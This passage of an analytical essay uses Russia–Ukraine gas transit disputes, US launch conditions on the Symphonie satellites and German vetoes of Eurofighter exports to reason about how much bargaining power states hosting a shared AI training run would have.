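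In the summer of 2022 Gazprom reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1 in stages and then stopped it. Gazprom blamed faulty turbines, but the German government called this a pretext. Explosions that September wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipes. Russian gas continued to cross Ukraine through almost three years of war. Transit ended on 1 January 2025, after Ukraine refused to renew the contract.

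In the 2006 and 2009 disputes, Ukraine wanted the gas to flow again on better terms, but in 2025 it wanted Russia to lose the revenue, and no transit fee that Moscow could sensibly have paid would have changed its mind. A host country can therefore start by bargaining over a halt and later want the halt for its own sake, even if the pipes and its legal powers over them stay the same.

Nord Stream removed the transit countries' power to interrupt Europe's gas supply, but Gazprom could still interrupt it and had less reason to fear a response.

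### Who held up whom

The case that Ukraine held up Russia starts with Russia's investment in Siberian gas fields, whose output it could sell at a good price only in Europe, where it had long-term contracts with buyers. Whenever Russia withheld Ukraine's gas, Ukraine could take gas in transit to Europe. Pirani and colleagues call Ukraine's near-monopoly over the transit route its "ultimate bargaining chip". They estimate that Ukraine paid $115 per thousand cubic metres less than the netback price in 2006. On the roughly 53 billion cubic metres it imported, that discount was worth about $6 billion, nearly three times the value of the transit services it provided.

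There is also a good case that Russia held up Ukraine. Soviet planners had built Ukrainian industry around cheap gas, and by 2006 Gazprom was buying up all of Turkmenistan's exports, so Ukraine could no longer buy directly from its main alternative supplier. Gazprom raised its demands in midwinter against a country close to bankruptcy, whose steel output had fallen by almost half. It raised prices more slowly for Belarus and Armenia, which shared ownership of their pipelines with Russia, than for Georgia and Ukraine, which were distancing themselves from Moscow. On this view, Ukraine's power to close the pipes protected it. An analysis published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, calls this power one of the few important tools that could keep Russian policy in check. The kill switches in Forethought's proposal are similarly meant to restrain the United States.

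The choice between these accounts depends partly on what Ukraine would have paid without a pipeline to close. Ukraine received an enormous discount from the netback price, but Hubert and Ikonnikova do not think European prices are the right comparison. Latvia and Lithuania, which had no major export route to threaten, paid Gazprom about $50 in late 2001, when western Europe paid $100 to $120. Compared with the Latvian and Lithuanian price, most of Ukraine's discount at the time disappears. Partners in a training run would have the same difficulty judging whether a host's new terms were extortionate, because they would first have to agree on what terms were fair.

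I think both accounts are right, about different years.

Russia and Ukraine each had investments that the other could exploit. Ukraine did better than Russia in the 2006 dispute, when Russia was unwilling to leave its European customers short of gas. In 2009 Russia was willing to do so, which probably deprived Ukraine of its most effective threat.

It is even harder to say who caused the stoppage itself. On the day the gas stopped, Barysch wrote in *Just another gas crisis?* (2009) that outsiders could hardly tell which side was at fault, and Westphal still found it difficult eight months later. Both sides had technical explanations, such as compressor gas and the lack of an agreement on daily volumes. The monitors could measure the flow but not make either side restart it. Ukraine had ratified the Energy Charter Treaty, which forbids interrupting transit during a dispute.

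The risk of losing future business did not prevent the halt either. Russia and Ukraine expected to trade for decades, yet both let their reputations suffer. Long interruptions were still rare. Hubert and Ikonnikova observe that the parties usually kept the gas moving but never found a lasting way to divide the profit. This fits Klein's expectation that hold-up mostly appears in the terms of a deal.

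### Measuring a transit country's power

Hubert and Ikonnikova used the Shapley value to estimate how the profit would be divided. This value gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join.

If the only route runs through Ukraine, neither Russia nor Ukraine can earn anything alone, so whichever joins second adds the whole profit. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2.

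If there is also an equally cheap route that needs both Belarus and Poland, the four countries can join in 24 different orders. In each order, the country that completes the first working route adds the whole profit.

- Ukraine does so in 6 orders. It joins after Russia in 12, but in 6 of those Belarus and Poland are already there and Ukraine adds nothing. Its share is 1/4.
- Belarus does so in 2 orders, when Russia and Poland have joined and Ukraine has not. Its share is 1/12, and Poland's is the same.
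- Russia does so in the remaining 14 orders, so its share is 7/12.

The second route, through Belarus and Poland, halves Ukraine's share, but Russia keeps only a third of what Ukraine loses. Belarus and Poland take the rest because Russia needs their consent. If Russia can build an equally cheap direct link to its customers, it gets the whole profit.

The economist Roger Myerson showed that, under the Shapley value, what one party would lose if a second withdrew always equals what the second would lose if the first withdrew. A transit country that threatens a boycott therefore faces an equally damaging threat in return.

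### The calibrated model

Real pipelines differ in cost and capacity, so Hubert and Ikonnikova modelled seven countries using estimates for the early 2000s. With existing pipelines only, Russia and Ukraine together could earn 92 per cent of the maximum profit, Russia and Belarus 51 per cent, and all three 100 per cent. Ukraine therefore adds 92 percentage points if only Russia has joined before it, 49 if both Russia and Belarus have, and nothing if Russia has not. Its average contribution over the six possible joining orders is about 32 per cent of the maximum profit.

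In the next step of the model, the countries can build new pipes. Russia could build Nord Stream without any transit country's consent and earn 57 per cent of the maximum profit on its own. If new pipes were available immediately, Ukraine's share would fall to 10 per cent. The option to build changes the bargain even though no new pipes are needed, because the existing ones can already carry the most profitable volume.

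A new pipeline takes years to build. Hubert and Ikonnikova therefore took a weighted average of the two results, giving the result with new pipes a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *t* is the delay in years and *r* is the annual rate at which the countries discount future profits. With a four-year delay and a 10 per cent discount rate, this weight is about 68 per cent and Ukraine's share is 16.8 per cent.

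| Pipes available | Russia | Ukraine | Belarus | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pipes only | 57.1% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Existing pipes and a new route through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia | 59.2% | 23.5% | 13.2% | 4.2% |
| Existing pipes and Nord Stream | 79.7% | 15.1% | 5.2% | 0% |
| All new pipes, at once | 82.4% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| All new pipes, after four years | 74.5% | 16.8% | 6.5% | 2.2% |

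The land route around Ukraine would reduce Ukraine's share by more than 8 percentage points but raise Russia's by only 2. Nord Stream was by far the most expensive option, but it would raise Russia's share by more than 22 points. Removing Nord Stream from the full set of options lowers Russia's share from 82 to 63 per cent, while removing any other pipeline lowers it by at most half a point.

The results are sensitive to the assumed delay and discount rate. Ukraine's share is 20.9 per cent with a five-year delay and a 15 per cent discount rate, but 12.8 per cent with a three-year delay and a 5 per cent rate. Hubert and Ikonnikova admit that they have little evidence about the discount rates governments use in such negotiations.

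### Testing the model against the agreements of 2001–02

To see whether the model matched real bargains, Hubert and Ikonnikova estimated what Ukraine received under the agreements of 2001 and 2002. Ukraine got about 25 billion cubic metres of gas a year as payment for transit and bought about 30 billion more at roughly $40 per thousand cubic metres. That price included a discount only if Ukraine would have paid more without its pipelines. If it would have paid $60, for example, the discount was worth another 10 billion cubic metres.

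They then divided Ukraine's benefit by all the gas there was to share, after deducting a fifth to cover Russia's costs. This puts Ukraine's share between 17.0 and 22.4 per cent. The deduction is a guess, which they call a bold assumption. Without it, the low end of the range would fall to 13.6 per cent, and deducting a third would raise the high end to 26.9 per cent. They also assume that Russia did not sell cheap gas to buy political favours, which they consider unlikely in those years.

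The model's figure for Ukraine, 16.8 per cent, is just below the estimated range. Its figure for Belarus, 6.5 per cent, is at the top of the estimated range of 5.7 to 6.5 per cent. Hubert and Ikonnikova suggest that the model slightly understates Ukraine's bargaining power because Yamal 1 had not reached full capacity in 2001 and because gas for south-eastern Europe was harder to route around Ukraine. The match is encouraging but not strong evidence, since it covers two countries at one time and a different delay would have produced a different result. There is stronger support for the broader finding that Ukraine received less than its control of the existing pipes would suggest, but more than it would have if Russia could have replaced them overnight.

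The nucleolus, an alternative to the Shapley value, is the division that makes the worst-treated group of countries as well off as possible relative to what that group could earn by itself. In this model, each transit country gets half of what everyone together would lose if that country left. Ukraine's contribution when Russia has no other partner raises its Shapley value but does not affect its share under the nucleolus. That share is 24.5 per cent with existing pipes, 4 per cent if new ones can be built instantly and 10 per cent with the four-year delay. The last figure is well below the estimate from the agreements, so Hubert and Ikonnikova prefer the Shapley value.

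Hubert and Ikonnikova also calculated the core, the set of divisions that no group of countries could improve on by leaving and working on its own. With the four-year delay, Ukraine's share in the core is at most 20 per cent and Belarus's at most 5 per cent. The estimated share for Belarus is above its limit, as is part of the estimated range for Ukraine. They suggest that this may explain why the three countries struggled to reach a lasting settlement. Russia had reason to keep looking for a way out of a bargain that gave Ukraine and Belarus so much.

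### Whether the bypass was worth building

Hubert and Cobanli (2012), in *Pipeline Power*, extended the analysis to rival producers and European buyers. They assumed that the pipelines of 2009 could already deliver all the gas worth delivering, so in their model Nord Stream adds nothing to total profit and only changes who receives it.

*Gas-Pipelines & Power* (Hubert 2015) reports that, measured by the Shapley value, Nord Stream raises Russia's share of the total surplus by 3.0 percentage points and lowers Ukraine's by 2.5 and Belarus's by 0.8. A gain of one point justifies an investment of about €11 billion, so Russia's gain would have justified spending about €33 billion on the pipeline, which cost €12–15 billion. South Stream, a similar project under the Black Sea that Russia cancelled in 2014, would have added only 0.8 points for Russia once Nord Stream existed, at a cost of €22–30 billion.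 When Hubert used the nucleolus instead, neither pipeline changed the balance of power significantly, so the case for Nord Stream as a bargaining tool depends on the Shapley value being the better guide.

If it is, Russia and its German partners spent billions of euros largely to change how the profit was divided. Repairing Ukraine's old compressors would have added capacity at less than a quarter of Nord Stream's cost per unit, though only up to about 15 billion cubic metres a year. In earlier work, Hubert and Ikonnikova found that when countries cannot commit to future terms, Russia has a strong incentive to overbuild the expensive pipeline it controls and invest too little in the cheaper one outside its control. Grossman and Hart's theory predicts this kind of distortion.

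### Applying this to a training run

The gas disputes suggest that a host's power depends on how quickly its partners can replace it, and that replacement capacity is worth much less if it is in another country whose government can withhold it. If either of two hosts could carry out the whole training run alone, the Shapley value would give the partners 2/3 of the profit and each host 1/6. If the alternative to the first host needed two governments' consent, the partners would get only 7/12, as Russia does in the simple case. If the partners had enough spare chips on their own soil, they would not have to pay the hosts anything for their power to halt the run.

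Forethought's proposal would create more vetoes than the gas trade had. Suppose that each of its nine founders could stop the whole run, that the others could not work around a halt, and that none could achieve anything alone. Each would then have a Shapley value of 1/9, or about 11 per cent, although an ally with an equal share of the founders' equity would own less than 2 per cent. In practice the United States could achieve a great deal alone, so its share would be larger and the allies' shares smaller. More spare capacity at home would widen this gap. But if the United States no longer needed its allies' sites, it could also take over the project more easily, just as Russia had less to fear from Ukraine once it had Nord Stream.

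The comparison between gas transit and AI training is weakest on timescale. Gas flows for decades, so a pipeline that opens in four years can still influence today's bargain. A training run lasts for months, so partners whose run has stopped need spare chips that already exist, because a new data centre would take years to build.

A short delay also matters more when the run has less time left. In Hubert and Ikonnikova's formula, which assumes that the business continues indefinitely, existing equipment has a weight of only about 2 per cent if replacing it takes 90 days, at 10 per cent discounting. A host with Ukraine's figures would then get between 10 and 11 per cent of the profit. If a run had 180 days left and its value built up evenly, the 90-day replacement time would be half of what remained. The existing equipment would therefore have a weight of one half, and the same host would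 get about 21 per cent. With 90 days left, no replacement would arrive in time, and the host would get the full 32 per cent.

This calculation probably exaggerates the host's power, because a run does not end on a fixed date. If the partners have a checkpoint, they can wait 90 days and finish the model late. Their loss then depends on how much the delay reduces the model's value. Gas that stays in the ground can be sold the following year, though perhaps at a lower price, whereas a model that finishes late may have permanently lost its lead.

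A state that hosts computing equipment may also be able to take something more lasting than Ukraine could. Ukraine could divert gas only while it was flowing, and Russia could end the diversion by closing the valve, though this would also cut off its own customers. A host that obtained a complete copy of the model's weights could keep using them after its partners had left. It would then have less to lose if the run never resumed, which would make its threat to halt the run more credible.

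## American rockets and Europe's Symphonie satellites

Ukraine and Belarus, in their disputes with Russia, mostly wanted the gas to keep flowing on better terms. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie communications satellites in the early 1970s, the United States instead stood to gain from keeping Symphonie out of the market. A successful European system would have competed with Intelsat, in which the United States held the largest share.

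France and West Germany merged their separate satellite projects in June 1967. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), they wanted to catch up with American aerospace technology, win more of Intelsat's contracts and gain political influence. The two satellites would link Europe with Africa, the Middle East and parts of the Americas. Each could carry two television channels, while Intelsat's newest model could carry twelve, so they posed little commercial threat by themselves. Washington worried more about what would follow them, because French officials had said unofficially that they hoped to build an operational system.

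### A launch with conditions

The European Launcher Development Organisation was building a rocket, Europa II, that was meant to carry Symphonie. As a precaution, Symphonie's directors asked NASA, the American space agency, in 1968 whether it would launch the satellites. NASA replied that October that it would, for a fee, if the two sides could agree that the project was experimental. Any later operational use would have to comply with Intelsat's rules.

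Robert Aubinière, who ran the French space agency, recalled in 1991 that the directors took this as a refusal to launch an operational satellite. At the time, however, he personally thought the reply was good, according to a telegram from the American embassy in Paris attached to the Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968). A French foreign ministry official also welcomed it, but regretted that the American definition of an experimental satellite seemed to exclude regular government traffic.

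In the memorandum, the White House official J. D. O'Connell explained why the Americans wanted conditions. He thought that any regional system outside Intelsat endangered the whole organisation. No country could set one up without launch services, which he called "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments". He advised against promising a launch even to Canada, which wanted a domestic system, because France would immediately ask for the same. His colleague O'Malley (1968), in *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, recommended voting against a European proposal on regional systems and postponing the question. Postponement suited the United States because it could withhold launches in the meantime.

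The United States had respectable reasons for protecting Intelsat. O'Connell feared that the heaviest users would design systems for themselves and neglect smaller countries. The CIA noted that Intelsat had to pay its own way, whereas governments could subsidise a regional system that took traffic from it. But American industry also benefited from Intelsat's monopoly. By 1971 the United States was providing 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital and receiving 92 per cent of its spending. Concern for the shared system and for American companies led to the same policy, so one cannot tell from the policy which mattered more.

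### Intelsat's rule on separate systems

Intelsat's interim agreements had ruled out separate satellite systems. The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, allows them under Article XIV, but members that want their own satellites for international public telecommunications must first consult Intelsat's Assembly of Parties, in which each government has one vote. Within six months, the Assembly must report whether it finds that the system is technically compatible with Intelsat, would cause "significant economic harm", or would hinder direct links through Intelsat's own satellites. Domestic systems need only a technical review by the Board of Governors, and systems used solely for national security are exempt.

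The Assembly's findings are only recommendations, so the rule itself did not forbid Europe from competing. The United States gave them force by making its launches depend on them. This made it important what would happen if neither side won the two-thirds majority the Assembly needed for a decision.

In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson, the American under secretary of state handling the talks, told his European counterpart that the United States would launch a satellite unless the Assembly found against it. Comsat, the American company that managed Intelsat, objected. Johnson then reversed the burden of proof in his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, sent to Comsat's president in January 1971. The Europeans would now have to persuade two thirds of the Assembly that their system would do no significant harm. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility"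 that they could do so against American opposition.

The change was large, as the following figures show for a vote in which all 77 members took part.

| American position | Votes Europe needed | Votes that could stop Europe |
|---|---|---|
| October 1970: launch unless the Assembly finds against the system | 26 | 52 |
| January 1971: promise a launch only if the Assembly finds in its favour | 52 | 26 |

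Some American officials thought these terms too harsh. NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971) describes a meeting that August at which two White House advisers, Edward David and Clay Whitehead, called a similar formula a "blatant U.S. veto". They wanted to sell the Europeans rockets to launch from European soil. Johnson's next letter to the Europeans, on 1 September, adopted part of this idea. It offered to sell rockets as well as launches, subject to the same conditions. The United States now also expected to launch any system that it had supported in Intelsat, even if the Assembly had not approved it. It promised only to consider each request for a system it had not supported.

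In a real concession, the letter also said that an example system the Europeans had presented would cause "measurable, but not significant" harm, and that the United States would expect to support it. But in June 1972 Johnson refused to support a system covering the whole European Broadcasting Area, which included North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. The United States would support a regional system only if the Europeans accepted its definition of their region.

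### How the satellites flew

Europa II failed on its first launch in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union said it could not launch Symphonie before 1976. France and West Germany therefore reached an agreement with the United States through an exchange of notes on 21 and 24 June 1974 (*Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*, Treaties and Other International Acts Series, 1974). The two European governments confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and agreed to conform to Intelsat's decisions if it ever became operational.

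Later company histories describe the terms more starkly. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* says that the United States forbade any commercial use. That fairly describes the effect, but the obligation was slightly narrower, because an operational Symphonie was still possible with Intelsat's approval. If Johnson's estimate of the voting was right, the United States could have blocked that approval.

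Changing rockets required new work on the satellites' connections to the launcher, the procedure for putting them into orbit and the test equipment, according to *The utilization programme for the Symphonie satellite*. ArianeGroup's *Symphonie 1 / 1974* dates the first satellite's launch to 19 December 1974. The second flew in August 1975. The ground stations could handle television, radio, telephone calls, telexes and data, but Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that the contract with NASA limited the satellites to experimental and humanitarian purposes.

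The American conditions therefore restricted what Symphonie could do but probably did little to delay its launch. By 1970 the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973, mainly because of the project's own difficulties. The CIA reported that the French and German governments took 16 months to choose a contractor and repeatedly reassigned work to keep their countries' shares equal. The planned cost rose from $40 million to almost $130 million. Europa's failure probably explains most of the remaining delay.

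Symphonie also helped the Europeans before it flew. Like Nord Stream in the gas disputes, it was a credible alternative that improved the terms of the existing arrangement. Foreign companies, most of them European, received none of the procurement for Intelsat's first generation of satellites but 28 to 37 per cent for the fourth. The CIA saw this as some evidence that building Symphonie had strengthened Europe's claim to contracts. It also credited pressure from Symphonie's backers, among others, with getting Intelsat to accept regional systems in principle.

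### How far Symphonie explains Ariane

On 31 July 1973 ministers from ten European countries approved a new rocket, later named Ariane. Its manufacturer, ArianeGroup, attributes the decision to the American refusal to launch the Symphonie satellites without a "draconian non-compete clause" (*The genesis of Ariane 1 and the start of a fabulous space journey for Europe*).

The ministers approved Ariane almost eleven months before the notes on Symphonie, so they were responding to the terms they expected and to years of changing American offers. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, nevertheless wrote that Ariane would never have won approval if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions. His judgement deserves weight, but nobody can test it, and it makes the Frenchmen who had argued for independence look right.

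West Germany's behaviour suggests that Symphonie alone was not enough to make governments support an independent rocket. Half of Symphonie was German, yet the German government withdrew its support for such a rocket after Europa II failed. Only France and Belgium backed one throughout. Successive French presidents wanted independence from the United States, and France had already built a launch site in French Guiana. The others agreed to Ariane as part of a package. As the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains, Germany wanted a leading role in Spacelab, a laboratory for the American Space Shuttle, and Britain wanted a maritime communications satellite.

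Europa's failure mattered as well, because it left Europe without a rocket of its own and led the French engineers to propose a simple design that would be less likely to overrun its budget. Venditti (2019) puts more emphasis on Europe's internal problems, describing the "byzantine complexity" of the industrial, financial and political policies that had hampered earlier attempts.

The American conditions probably did the most to change the argument about cost. In 1971 the council of the European Space Research Organisation agreed to prefer European rockets as long as they cost no more than 125 per cent of comparable foreign ones. If the United States refused to launch a satellite, this ceiling would no longer apply and members would accept the full cost of production and development. France could therefore use each American restriction to justify a rocket that its partners would otherwise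 have thought too expensive.

Ariane first flew in December 1979, five years after the first Symphonie satellite, so it came too late to free Symphonie from the American terms. It freed later satellites from them, and within about fifteen years it was carrying most of the world's commercial payloads. Johnson had told Comsat in 1971 that the United States would prefer Europe to give up its own rocket, but by protecting Comsat's market, the United States helped bring about Ariane.

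### Why payment did not settle the matter

The Europeans were always going to pay for the launches. In 1970 they also began discussing a much larger deal, in which they would help develop the Space Shuttle in return for guaranteed launches. The United States wanted them to cover at least 10 per cent of the estimated $10 billion cost. That $1 billion was about what they would have spent on their own rocket, and they could not afford both.

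NASA had been told to seek such participation, and the State Department favoured it for political reasons. But Comsat would have lost traffic to a European system without receiving any of the $1 billion. Whitehead, who ran the White House's telecommunications policy office, objected that the United States would be giving away its launch technology for a fraction of its value. In September 1971 the Americans stopped asking for a Shuttle contribution in return for launches, but they kept the conditions that protected Intelsat.

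The Symphonie talks suggest that paying a state to stop blocking can fail even when that state gains less from a delay than the two sides together would lose, because the money may go to the government while the delay benefits a company that influences the government. The government could compensate the company, but it would have to admit that it was being paid to expose the company to competition.

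The Americans also worried about hold-up. In notes from March 1972, later published by NASA, its deputy administrator George Low recorded a White House concern about depending on Europeans for part of the Shuttle "in case they want to hold us up for it". One adviser wanted to let the Europeans build at most a laboratory module, which became Spacelab. The Shuttle could fly without it, so Europe could not have grounded the programme by refusing to deliver.

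### A host with its own AI programme

A host that runs a national AI programme alongside the shared one would be in a similar position to the United States in 1974, controlling something its partners needed while having an interest in a competitor. The comparison is not exact, because the United States was protecting a shared system from a regional rival, while this host would obstruct the shared project to protect its national one. Forethought's ban on outside training would prevent this conflict of interest only if the host complied.

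Such a host might accept a restriction on the finished model even if it would refuse money. In the earlier example with no possible deal, the host gained $15 million a day from the delay, or $11 million after its own losses, while the halt cost its partners only $10 million. Suppose the partners promise not to sell the model in the national company's main markets. If this protects $12 million of the host's $15 million and costs the partners $6 million a day, both sides do better than under a halt. France and Germany made this kind of bargain when they accepted experimental satellites instead of none.

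The host would then have to trust its partners to keep the promise. The United States could not bring a satellite back from orbit, though in the first months it could have withheld the second launch. A host has even less leverage once its partners have copied the weights and moved them abroad, so it would have reason to demand the restriction before training ends or to insist on keeping control of the weights.

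A host might also get the delay it wanted without ordering a halt. It could ask for further safety tests, and it might have good reasons for some of them. The American officials who wanted to postpone a decision in 1968 similarly did not have to refuse anyone outright, and "significant economic harm" was vague enough to support a long argument. Intelsat's six-month limit on such reviews was reasonable for satellites that took years to build, but a six-month review could last longer than a training run.

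The threat of losing future business would restrain this host less than one that wanted money. Ariane first flew more than six years after Europe decided to build it, and Intelsat did not face competition from regional systems until the 1980s, according to Hadshar. If a government believed that the next model would determine which country led in AI, it might accept its partners building their next data centre elsewhere.

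## German consent to Eurofighter exports

The United States put conditions on launching the Symphonie satellites to protect a business they threatened. Germany, by contrast, acted against its commercial interest when it obstructed exports of the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft it builds with Britain, Italy and Spain. German factories earn money whenever a partner sells the aircraft abroad, but Germany held up a British sale to Saudi Arabia for more than five years and later blocked one to Turkey. It cited human rights both times, and its partners had to judge how much to believe that explanation.

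### Why one partner can block a sale

Airbus, Britain's BAE Systems and Italy's Leonardo are the main manufacturers, and each partner country makes parts that the others don't. Airbus in Germany builds most of the main fuselage for every Eurofighter, according to Aviation Week's *German Government No Longer Opposing British Sale Of Eurofighters To Saudi Arabia*. Germany must approve the export of those fuselages even when British workers assemble the aircraft and a British company sells it. Italy and Spain have the same power over the parts they make. A refusal does less damage than halting a training run would, because the partners can keep building aircraft for their own air forces.

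The partners had counted on exports, though. The RAF's *Eurofighter Typhoon* quotes advice to Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, that the participating countries might need 800 to 1,000 aircraft and could expect to sell almost as many elsewhere. Eurofighter's *The Programme* now reports about 770 orders in total. Development costs about the same however many aircraft are built, so each lost export order leaves the partners' taxpayers to cover more of it.

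Three of the four governments signed a memorandum on developing the aircraft in May 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. In Hansard (1994), a defence minister, Roger Freeman, said that during the development phase the manufacturers had to inform the four governments before selling aircraft or production licences to anyone else. The governments could then forbid the sale or attach conditions. The rule Freeman described contains no promise to let a partner's sale go ahead. It also applies only to the development phase, so we cannot tell from it whether Germany broke its word in the later disputes.

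### Saudi Arabia, 2018 to 2024

Saudi Arabia had bought 72 Eurofighters and wanted 48 more. In October 2018 Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi columnist for the *Washington Post*, in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Angela Merkel's government responded with an arms embargo, which blocked the new order. It also cited the war in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was fighting the Houthi movement. *Germany, Eurofighter and Saudi Arabia* (Tran, 2024) puts the order's reported value at £10 billion.

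At first the embargo also held up spare parts for the Eurofighters and older Tornado jets that the Saudi air force was already flying. Several European governments lobbied against this, and Germany then limited the embargo to new sales. A working paper from BAKS (2019), the German government's academy for security policy, notes that the coalition used both types of aircraft in its air strikes. A shortage of spares might have grounded some of them, whereas new jets would have taken years to arrive. Germany thus dropped the restriction most likely to affect the war, while its remaining ban on new sales lost Britain an order. Concern for Yemen alone does not easily explain this choice, though Germany may have felt bound by existing contracts.

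By 2023 Britain was arguing that Saudi Arabia's better relations with Iran had removed Germany's grounds for refusing, according to Middle East Eye's *Germany rewards Saudi Arabia for its 'constructive' Israel stance*. On 7 January 2024 the German foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said during a visit to Israel that Germany would no longer oppose the sale. The next day a government spokesman explained that Saudi Eurofighters had shot down Houthi missiles headed for Israel. Overt Defense's *Germany Announces Resumption Of Arms Shipments To Saudi Arabia* (2024) notes that the decision contradicted the governing parties' 2021 coalition agreement.

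Germany still had its original concern about Saudi Arabia when it consented to the exports. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, admitted that the country's human rights record "still doesn't meet our standards", as The Aviationist's *Germany Drops Objection To Supplying Eurofighter Jets To Saudi Arabia* (2024) reports. But the government had come to give more weight to Israel's security.

### Turkey, 2025

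Turkey wanted 40 Eurofighters, and Britain led the negotiations. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said in October 2024 that he was open to the sale, but his coalition collapsed before deciding. In March 2025 Turkey arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and an opposition leader. Defence Industry Europe's *Germany blocks Eurofighter jet sale to Turkey amid political concerns* cites a *Handelsblatt* report that Scholz's caretaker government refused the export on 17 April, calling the arrest an "assault on Turkish democracy". Italy, Spain and Britain had already agreed to the sale, according to To Vima's *Berlin Clears Path for Eurofighter Deal with Turkey, Marking Policy Shift*.

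The refusal lasted about three months. On 23 July, while İmamoğlu was still in prison, the new government of Friedrich Merz sent Turkey written approval. Britain and Turkey signed a preliminary agreement the same day.

News reports differed on why Germany had objected. Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025) attributed the objection to tension between Turkey and Greece. An Agence France-Presse report in Ahram Online, *Germany approves Eurofighter jet delivery to Turkey* (2025), mentioned Germany's quarrel with Turkey over the war in Gaza. TurDef's *Germany Vetoes Eurofighter Typhoon Sale to Turkiye* suggested that international relations may have played an undisclosed part.

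Some evidence supports the Greek explanation. The German government discussed the permit with the Greek prime minister before granting it, according to Harici's *Germany approves sale of 40 Eurofighter jets to Türkiye, reports Spiegel*. Greece has no share in the Eurofighter and flies French Rafales, but it could still try to influence a partner that had a veto. Partners in a shared training run might likewise have to bargain with a host over the concerns of a country that never joined.

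### What the delay cost, and whether anyone paid

In February 2019 Jeremy Hunt, the British foreign secretary, wrote to his German counterpart that he was very worried about the effect of German export policy on British and European defence companies. The French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that joint weapons programmes made no sense if export bans applied to them. Géhin and Quéau (2021) quote both complaints in *L'ombre d'un doute*. The broadcaster DW reported that Tom Enders, the head of Airbus, called the German policy divisive and warned that companies might have to develop "German-free" product lines.

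These statements don't include an estimate of what the delay cost. The £10 billion is the value of the Saudi order, which is much more than the cost of waiting for it. As an invented example, suppose the order would have earned the manufacturers a 10 per cent profit, or £1 billion. At a 5 per cent discount rate, a five-year delay would reduce the present value of that profit to £784 million, a loss of about £216 million. Keeping a production line open in the meantime would add to the loss. The greater danger was that Saudi Arabia, which had shown interest in the Rafale, would buy it instead, and the manufacturers would lose the whole profit.

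Géhin and Quéau describe a smaller case in which the harm was easier to see. Nicolas Industrie, a French company, was making heavy towing vehicles for a Saudi order placed through the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. When Germany blocked the export, Nicolas lost half its jobs. Its main shareholder was German, and the remaining work moved to Germany. There is no sign that Berlin intended this, but French officials were understandably angry that a German decision on principle had led to French work moving to Germany.

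No payment or concession from the partners appears in the public explanations for the two Eurofighter reversals. Germany did gain from consenting, since its factories would share in the orders and the Saudi air force was helping to protect Israel. But the industrial benefit was available from the start, so it cannot explain why Germany first refused and later agreed. A private concession remains possible, because governments trade favours over many subjects at once and neither side would have much reason to announce that Germany had dropped a human-rights objection in exchange for something else.

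### Telling principle from leverage

A government that wants a better deal can give its partners the same reasons for refusing as one that objects on principle. Suppose Germany had wanted a larger share of the work on the Eurofighter's next upgrade. It could have cited Khashoggi's murder and the war in Yemen, waited for Britain to grow impatient, and raised the upgrade in separate talks a few months later. Britain could not have proved that the two were connected.

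The Saudi case still doesn't look like extortion. Germany gave up business for its own companies for more than five years without making any demand that became public. The refusal itself must have been worth something to Germany, so R in the earlier formula was well above zero.

It is less clear that conviction was the reason Germany valued a refusal. BAKS calculates that Germany approved €5.2 billion of arms exports to the countries of the Saudi-led coalition between 2015 and 2018, during the war in Yemen. Even in the first half of 2019, Germany issued two new licences for Saudi Arabia, worth €831,000. Khashoggi's murder caused an outcry that the bombing had not, and ministers may have cared mainly about how a sale would look to their voters. Germany's refusal to export to Turkey also fits this reading, because a caretaker government made it and a new coalition withdrew it while the mayor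 was still in prison.

A host government that answers to its voters is in some ways harder for its partners to deal with than one that wants money. Britain could not easily compensate German politicians for looking complicit in a murder, and any payment would have made them look worse. It had to wait until events made approval politically acceptable in Germany. A government under public pressure to stop a training run might also be unable to accept a good offer.

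### The German defence and the partners' complaint

Germany's legal case for its veto is respectable. The Arms Trade Treaty and the European Union's common position on arms exports both require each exporting state to consider whether a buyer might use the weapons to violate human rights or the laws of war. Under the common position, national economic interests must not influence that assessment. Britain's role as the seller would hardly have excused Germany for licensing fuselages for aircraft that it expected to be used to bomb civilians.

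The Green politicians Keul and Bütikofer (2019) accepted in *Gegenseitiges Vertrauen durch gemeinsame Exportkontrolle* that joint projects with France could save money, but objected to planning them as export successes from the start. They argued that European security required more scrutiny of potential buyers.

They were replying to *Vom „German-free“ zum gegenseitigen Vertrauen*, in which the French ambassador in Berlin, Descôtes (2019), gave her personal view of the partners' complaint. She thought German export policy was more unpredictable than strict, and followed domestic politics. A seal, a ball bearing or a gearbox from Germany could give Berlin a veto over an otherwise French product. Some applications took more than a year, and French companies meanwhile paid penalties for late delivery or lost the contract. The problem also affected sales to Senegal, India, Indonesia and Niger,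 none of which was fighting in Yemen.

Descôtes argued that Europeans could not have a competitive arms industry, limited defence budgets and unilateral export bans all at once. The United States planned to build at least 3,100 F-35s, she said, while the countries developing a new European fighter would order only a few hundred. She also pointed out that France had itself given up a sale on political grounds when it decided not to deliver two helicopter carriers to Russia after the 2014 crisis in Ukraine.

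Like Nord Stream, the "German-free" products that she and Enders described were a more expensive option that depended on one fewer government. The threat to build them gave Germany a reason to bargain over its veto, since it stood to lose both orders and influence.

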